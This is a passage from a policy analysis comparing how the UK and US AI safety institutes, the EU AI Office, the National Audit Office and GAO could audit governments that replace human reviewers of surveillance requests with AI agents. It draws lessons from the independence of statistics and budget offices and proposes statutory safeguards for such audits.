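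No audit office has access to unreleased models. This hardly matters for monitoring the government's own conduct, because the police and the benefits office use products they have already bought. Auditors would need help with technical questions, such as whether an AI agent obeys hidden instructions. GAO has a chief scientist and recently published *AI and Cybersecurity*, a study of AI in cyberattacks and defence, but it does not test leading models as UK AISI does. It could commission tests from a university or the institutes.

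The auditors could also examine the institutes. GAO's right to records covers the Commerce Department, so it could ask for any assessments that the US centre finished but did not publish, and for the reported instruction to stop. Officials might respond as they did over DOGE, and classification would limit what GAO could publish. The NAO has similar access to the Cabinet Office, which took over responsibility for UK AISI in July 2026, so its access extends to the institute's papers.

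The main gap in audit offices' access is inside companies. GAO and the NAO can see many contractors' records about government work, including what a developer agreed to build for a ministry, but they have no right to learn who inside the company uses its best unreleased model or how much computing power that work gets.

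## What would happen to a finding against the government?

An audit office would probably publish a finding against the government, though GAO might first have to fight for the evidence. Neither AI institute would likely write one, and the EU AI Office would probably leave the matter to a national authority. Budget and statistics offices regularly publish figures that embarrass ministers, and their history suggests which rules would protect whoever writes such a finding.

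### An invented case

Suppose an interior ministry employs 40 officials to review officers' requests to read someone's messages or track a phone. The officials reject one request in ten. Over one year the ministry replaces 36 of them with AI agents, which reject one in a hundred. One office can rewrite the agents' instructions, and it keeps no record of the changes.

The adverse finding is that 36 people who could have refused an improper request are gone, and that nobody outside one office can tell what the agents would do with such a request. The finding is not about motives. The ministry may have had good reasons, since the agents clear the queue overnight and the officials may have rejected many requests over badly completed forms. The evidence is in the staffing figures, the supplier's contract, the log of requests and the agents' instructions, all held by the ministry.

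### Five hosts, one finding

In Britain the ministry would be the Home Office, which also partners with UK AISI's criminal misuse team. The institute would have to ask for the records as a favour, and the Home Office could ignore the request. If the Home Office lent it the agents, the institute's testers could measure better than anyone else in government which improper requests the agents approve. The director, Henry de Zoete, would presumably sign the report, and a minister could stop it with a phone call. De Zoete would be risking a job that no law protects, and his staff would probably lose their access to the Home Office.

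A recent episode shows how a warning from the institute can become public. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair the other Commons committees, about the danger of AI that improves itself without human control. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked the institute to publish the letter that had briefed him on the risks. He deserves credit for that, but the letter supported a case he wanted to make, and a letter about the Home Office would also go to his office.

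In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security would hold the records. The centre could not demand them, and according to Transformer, nobody in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to its staff. Its acting head, Arvind Raman, would sign the report, but the White House could stop it, as it reportedly did in June with assessments of companies' models. A civil liberties group that suspected the same thing might not do better. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that this force will lead the government's engagement with public interest groups, and its head, Jay Clayton, also oversees the intelligence agencies. A scientist who pressed the finding would remember that Collin Burns was director for only four days.

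The EU AI Office could question the company that built the agents, provided the company had built them on its own model, but it could not question the ministry. It is doubtful that the agents would count as high-risk under the AI Act, because the Act's list of police uses mostly covers tools that assess suspects or evidence, and these agents assess other officials' paperwork. The ministry might also claim that the agents serve only national security, which would exempt them from the Act. The Commission officials who wrote the report would risk little, because no minister could dismiss them. But the Office's job is to enforce the Act, and replacing reviewers may not violate it.

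The NAO has a legal right to the Home Office's records. The Home Office might argue over the wording for weeks, but it could not stop the Comptroller and Auditor General from signing the report. He could report that four reviewers remained, that rejections had fallen by 90%, and that nobody recorded changes to the instructions, though he could not call replacing the reviewers a bad policy. The Public Accounts Committee could then question the Home Office's top official in public. He would face some ill will at the Home Office, but only a vote of both Houses can remove him. If the requests came from MI5, he would probably have to leave out most of these findings.

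GAO has a similar right to Homeland Security's records, but agencies refused to answer its questions about DOGE. It might end up publishing a report on the refusal. The comptroller general would sign the report, and the White House could not stop it. In response, GAO's opponents in Congress might again propose a deep cut to its next budget.

The grades below are this reference's own judgement of how each host would do with this finding.

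| Test | UK AISI | US centre | EU AI Office | NAO | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Fail | Fail | Fail | Partly; cannot question the policy's merits | Pass |
| Access to information | Fail | Fail | Fail; can ask the supplier only | Pass | Partly; agencies have refused |
| Independence | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | In doubt while the Senate considers Eric Ueland |
| Freedom to publish | Fail | Fail | Partly; publishes breaches of the Act | Pass, except on intelligence | Pass, except on classified matters |
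| Competence | Partly; knows models | Partly; knows models | Partly; knows models and the law | Partly; knows ministries | Partly; knows agencies |

The NAO's grades may be too high, because no recent British government has tried hard to obstruct it. GAO's legal rights also looked strong until the DOGE audit.

### Dismissals and empty chairs

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and sharply revised down its figures for May and June. President Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* quotes his claim that the figures were "rigged in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad". Mutikani (2026) notes in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that he had no evidence.

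Under the statute published on govinfo, McEntarfer's term as commissioner was four years "unless sooner removed", so the President could end it early without a reason.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official economic forecasts and judges whether the government is meeting its own fiscal targets, has better protection. Under the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, its chair and the two other members of its main committee serve five-year terms. The Chancellor, who runs the Treasury, can dismiss them only on listed grounds, such as misconduct, and only with the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee. The consent requirement is the stronger protection, because one of the listed grounds is failing to comply with the terms of appointment, and the Chancellor writes some of those terms. The Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility*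 (2026) quotes George Osborne, the Chancellor who proposed this veto, as wanting "absolutely no doubt that this is an independent body". The committee adds that his argument might apply to other bodies whose chairs the government appoints. UK AISI is an obvious candidate for the same protection. No Chancellor is known to have asked for a dismissal, so the rule may have deterred one or may never have been tested.

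Neither kind of term ensures that a vacancy is filled quickly. Richard Hughes resigned as head of the OBR in December 2025, after outsiders opened its forecast early on Budget day, and the Treasury took more than six months to nominate a successor. The post of National Statistician, the head of Britain's statistical service, also fell vacant that December, and the government filled it the following September, according to the Cabinet Office's *André Loranger appointed as new United Kingdom National Statistician* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics waited a year for a new head. Governments can be slow for innocent reasons, such as a shortage of good candidates, but an acting head has less authority to challenge them.

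The 2011 Act has one modest protection against vacancies, which is that they do not affect the validity of anything the OBR does. The statute for the American privacy board, which stalled without a quorum, has no such clause. A monitor's statute could go further by letting a legislative committee choose the head if the government has not named one within three months.

### Publication dates and early sight

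Trump's dismissal of McEntarfer did not change the figures. The bureau kept publishing on its usual calendar, except during a government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, and continued to report bad news. Its July 2026 report came out hours before the Senate confirmed her successor, Brett Matsumoto, and contained the largest downward revisions since the ones Trump fired her over. Mutikani found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the data.

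Other people helped bring this about. Some Republican senators opposed Trump's first nominee, a critic of the bureau, and he withdrew the nomination. Matsumoto is a career economist who promised that permanent staff would approve any change of method and announce it in advance. The method also helped. Hundreds of people produce a jobs figure by published rules, so a new commissioner would struggle to distort it unnoticed. A monitor's verdict on whether a check has weakened depends much more on judgement, and a new head could soften it with one edit. Publishing the counts, such as a drop from 40 reviewers to four, separately from the verdict would be safer, because readers would notice if the two no longer matched.

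Fixed publication dates don't cover decisions a government makes between them. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then Chancellor, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without an OBR forecast. The OBR had sent him a draft and offered to update it, but it could not publish an assessment that he hadn't requested. Investors sold British government bonds heavily, and Kwarteng lost his job three weeks later. Parliament changed the law in 2024, and the OBR now assesses very large measures whether or not the Treasury asks. A monitor would also need the right to report without being asked, because a ministry could otherwise replace its reviewers the week after an annual report and the change would go unreported until the next one.

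Ministers can also change what the OBR measures. The Treasury writes the fiscal rules that the OBR applies, and successive Chancellors have rewritten them. In the invented case, the Home Office could start counting each AI agent as a reviewer, which would raise the official number of reviewers. Whoever publishes the report should therefore also control the definitions.

Letting the government see results before publication is a smaller problem for statistics than for a monitor. Until 2017, British ministers and selected officials could see the main economic statistics up to 24 hours early. John Pullinger, then National Statistician, ended this for the Office for National Statistics, mainly to protect public trust, though other departments may still show ministers their own figures a day ahead. The White House still receives American jobs figures before publication. In June 2018, Trump hinted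 on Twitter that the figures were good an hour before their release. This broke the spirit of the rules, but a day's notice was too short for anyone to alter the report.

Auditors have to give a ministry weeks to respond to a draft report, because a report with factual mistakes would be unfair and easy to discredit. The Home Office could use those weeks to rehire a few reviewers or move the AI agents into a secret programme. The auditors could reduce this risk by copying all the records before they send the draft, showing the ministry the facts without the verdict, and publishing after a fixed number of days whether or not the ministry has replied.

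### Money and quality

The OBR's weakest point is its budget. The Treasury pays it whatever the Treasury "considers appropriate", so a Chancellor who couldn't dismiss the chair could still shrink the staff. The OBR has only 55 staff, according to ABC Money's *Chancellor approves Jayne Almond and Ciaran Martin for OBR oversight board* (2026). According to the same page, its non-executive members must report each year on whether the OBR has acted with complete discretion. Their terms ran out in June 2025, and the Chancellor approved two new members only in November 2026, although two non-executives were still serving in March 2026.

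Having the legislature vote the money is better, but it does not guarantee enough. Congress funds the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and Mutikani describes years of inadequate budgets under both parties. In 2025 the bureau cut its sample for consumer prices and dropped about 350 producer price indexes. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. During the 43-day shutdown it could not collect the data for October's unemployment rate, so the rate went unpublished for the first time in the bureau's history, without anyone having to censor it. A commission of MPs examines the NAO's budget, which avoids the Treasury's discretion. Money voted for several years at a time would also survive a shutdown.

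The UK Statistics Authority has most of the formal protections, and describes itself as an independent statutory body that reports directly to the UK's legislatures. Yet in 2023, too few people answered the Labour Force Survey run by its statistics arm, the ONS, for the results to be reliable. In the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee findings in full* (2026), the authority agrees with MPs that its own organisational culture was a significant factor in these problems, and concedes that poor data-sharing between departments slowed its progress. A monitor with perfect legal independence could likewise produce weak reports because its managers ignored bad news from their staff, or because ministries were slow to send records even though they had not refused to.

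### An institute that tests and an auditor that judges

The institutes understand AI models and the auditors understand ministries, so they could divide the work. Two recent British proposals come fairly close to this. In November the Commons business committee recommended that UK AISI supply technical evidence, a separate statutory regulator enforce the rules, and ministers decide what risks society should accept (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* describes a September proposal by MPs and peers for an independent statutory body to monitor harms from AI and oversee AI firms. Both proposals are mainly designed for companies. Letting ministers decide what risks to accept from companies makes sense, since voters can remove ministers, but in a report on the Home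 Office they would be deciding what risks to accept from their own colleagues.

In the invented case, the NAO would count the reviewers and the rejected requests itself. It would then ask UK AISI in writing how many of 500 improper requests the agents approve, and whether the office can change the agents' instructions without leaving a trace. If the testers answered "410" and "yes", the auditors would compare the 410 with what the human reviewers had done with similar requests, judge whether the check had weakened, and publish both answers beside their verdict.

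The OBR already works in a similar way. It judges the government's finances with statistics that the ONS collects. The arrangement keeps the statisticians out of arguments about the Budget, but it also meant that the OBR's forecasts became less reliable when the Labour Force Survey did.

A memorandum between the NAO and the Cabinet Office, where UK AISI now sits, could start this within months, perhaps with a dull system such as one that sorts benefits appeals. The Cabinet Office could end it at any time, though the NAO could report that it had. A statute would last longer, and it would need at least these provisions:

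- The NAO must publish a report on fixed indicators by a fixed date each year, and may report in between.
- Ministries must give the auditors a working copy of any AI system that takes over decisions from officials. The NAO's present right is to documents and explanations, and it is not obvious that this covers running software.
- UK AISI must answer the auditors' questions by a deadline, and no minister may see the answers first.
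- The auditors publish the answers in full, unless an outside judge such as the Investigatory Powers Commissioner agrees that a passage would harm security.
- The commission of MPs that examines the NAO's budget also examines the money for this work.

Even then, ministers would control UK AISI's staff and priorities. They could leave the institute with too few people to test well, and its results would be useless even if they arrived on time. That is another reason for the auditors to have a second supplier. The Home Office could also argue that replacing reviewers is a policy whose merits the NAO is not allowed to question, which is a good reason to limit the indicators to counts and controls. And the institute and the auditors could blame each other for a mistake, with the institute saying it only ran the tests and the auditors saying they only relied on them.

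The auditors would also face political blame. Investment Week's *MPs warn policymakers to stop using OBR as scapegoat* (2026) reports that the Treasury Committee complained about policymakers blaming the Office for Budget Responsibility for their own difficult decisions. A ministry told to rehire 36 reviewers would probably blame the NAO for the cost. The division of work would help UK AISI, because its testers would have reported a number and the auditors would have to defend the verdict.

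The division would be harder to maintain in the United States. Congress could order an annual GAO report in a spending or defence bill, which presidents seldom veto, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* the President would still control the centre's leaders and could tell them not to help GAO. GAO would then have to buy its tests from a university, which could examine the agents only if Homeland Security gave it a copy.
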